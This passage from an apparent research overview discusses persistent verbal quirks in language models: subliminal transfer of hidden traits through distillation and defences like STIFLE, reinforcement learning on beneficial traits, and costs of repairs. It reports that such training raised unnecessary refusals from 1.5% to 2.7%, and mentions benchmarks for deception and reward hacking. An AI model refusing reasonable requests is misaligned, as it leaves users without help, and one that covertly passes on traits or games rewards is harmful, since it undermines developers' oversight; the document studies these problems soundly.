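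The effect may also depend on the fine-tuning method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* reports that another group also found the effect only with low-rank training, but that group considers this part of the mechanism, not a flaw in the experiments. If either is right, developers who update all of a model's parameters may face less risk.

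Testing only for the original trait may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teacher models a favourite colour and found that student models sometimes became more likely to name a related colour. A developer who tested only for mentions of goblins could similarly miss an increase in mentions of trolls. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a more general method, STIFLE, which identifies hidden traits and prevents their transfer without harming performance on the intended task. The paper also reports subliminal transfer in all eight new kinds of training task that the researchers tried.

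### Rewarding good behaviour in general

Developers could also rely less on coverage by teaching a model general habits that apply to situations outside the training data. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. A language model wrote realistic conversations in which showing the trait was difficult, across 12 subject areas such as law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, which determined the reward for the model being trained.

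The researchers used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and standard data for the other 95%. They compared this model with one that had the same amount of training on standard data alone. The first model did better on 44 (83%) of 53 separate benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behaviour. Its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

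A control experiment shows that the reward was responsible for the improvement and that more varied prompts alone were not enough. A model trained on the same conversations, but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions, did not improve significantly on any of the ten benchmarks compared, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven.

The model also did better on 14 of the 16 benchmarks that drew on ChatGPT's production traffic, although the average gain there was smaller, at 3.6 points. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned to behave well on artificial tests.

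Such training may not remove a harmless verbal habit. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe benchmarks for faults such as deception, reward hacking and bad medical advice, but none they name counts unusual words or repeated metaphors. A model could improve on all of them and still use the same metaphor again and again.

There is little reason to expect the habit to disappear. An honest answer about yeast can be nautical or plain, so rewarding honesty gives nautical phrases a selective advantage close to zero, and the Beam equation predicts that they will stay about as common as before. The standard data, which make up 95% of the training, could still reward them. Beneficial traits might restrict the quirk to settings where it does less harm. For example, a model that pays attention to a user's welfare may avoid jokes about shipwrecks in a conversation about grief.

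Broad training on beneficial traits could even make a quirk harder to remove. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical advice, the average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144 for the ordinary model, but only from 0.455 to 0.336 for the model trained on beneficial traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can entrench a persona, and warn against locking in an undesirable one. If a verbal tic is part of the persona, training might entrench it along with the persona's honesty. Developers could easily check this by counting words in the answers both models have already written for the benchmarks.

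### What the repairs cost

Removing a quirk can also remove text that people wanted to keep. Suppose 0.1% of answers contain a misplaced nautical phrase, and another 0.2% use the same words properly, in answers about boats. A filter or penalty based only on the words will affect two proper uses for every misplaced one. OpenAI's search for creature words had the same problem with "frog". A language model acting as judge can take context into account, but it uses more compute and makes errors of its own.

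Repairing a reward model can also make a policy's answers less varied. Pathmanathan and Huang had each policy write 16 answers to the same prompt and measured how much the answers differed. With DPO, the repaired reward model led to slightly less variety in both wording and meaning than the original. With PPO, it led to slightly more variety in wording and slightly less in meaning. The changes from this single repair were small, but many repairs could make a model noticeably blander.

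Repairs can also produce new unwanted behaviour. The training on beneficial traits made the model refuse requests in 2.7% of everyday conversations, up from 1.5%. Users with reasonable questions may find unnecessary refusals more annoying than a quirk such as nautical phrasing. The refusals don't explain the improvement on the benchmarks, since the model still did better on 19 of 20 when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused.

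Removing one quirk may make others more common. Suppose a reward model gives any colourful metaphor a bonus of 0.2, and that nautical, railway and military metaphors each start at 1% of answers. With a KL weight of 0.05, full optimisation raises each kind to 21%. If developers add a penalty that eliminates the nautical ones, the other two rise to 26% each. Together, colourful metaphors fall only from 63% of answers to 53%, because the bonus is still there. Removing the bonus would deal with all three kinds, including any that the developers had not noticed.
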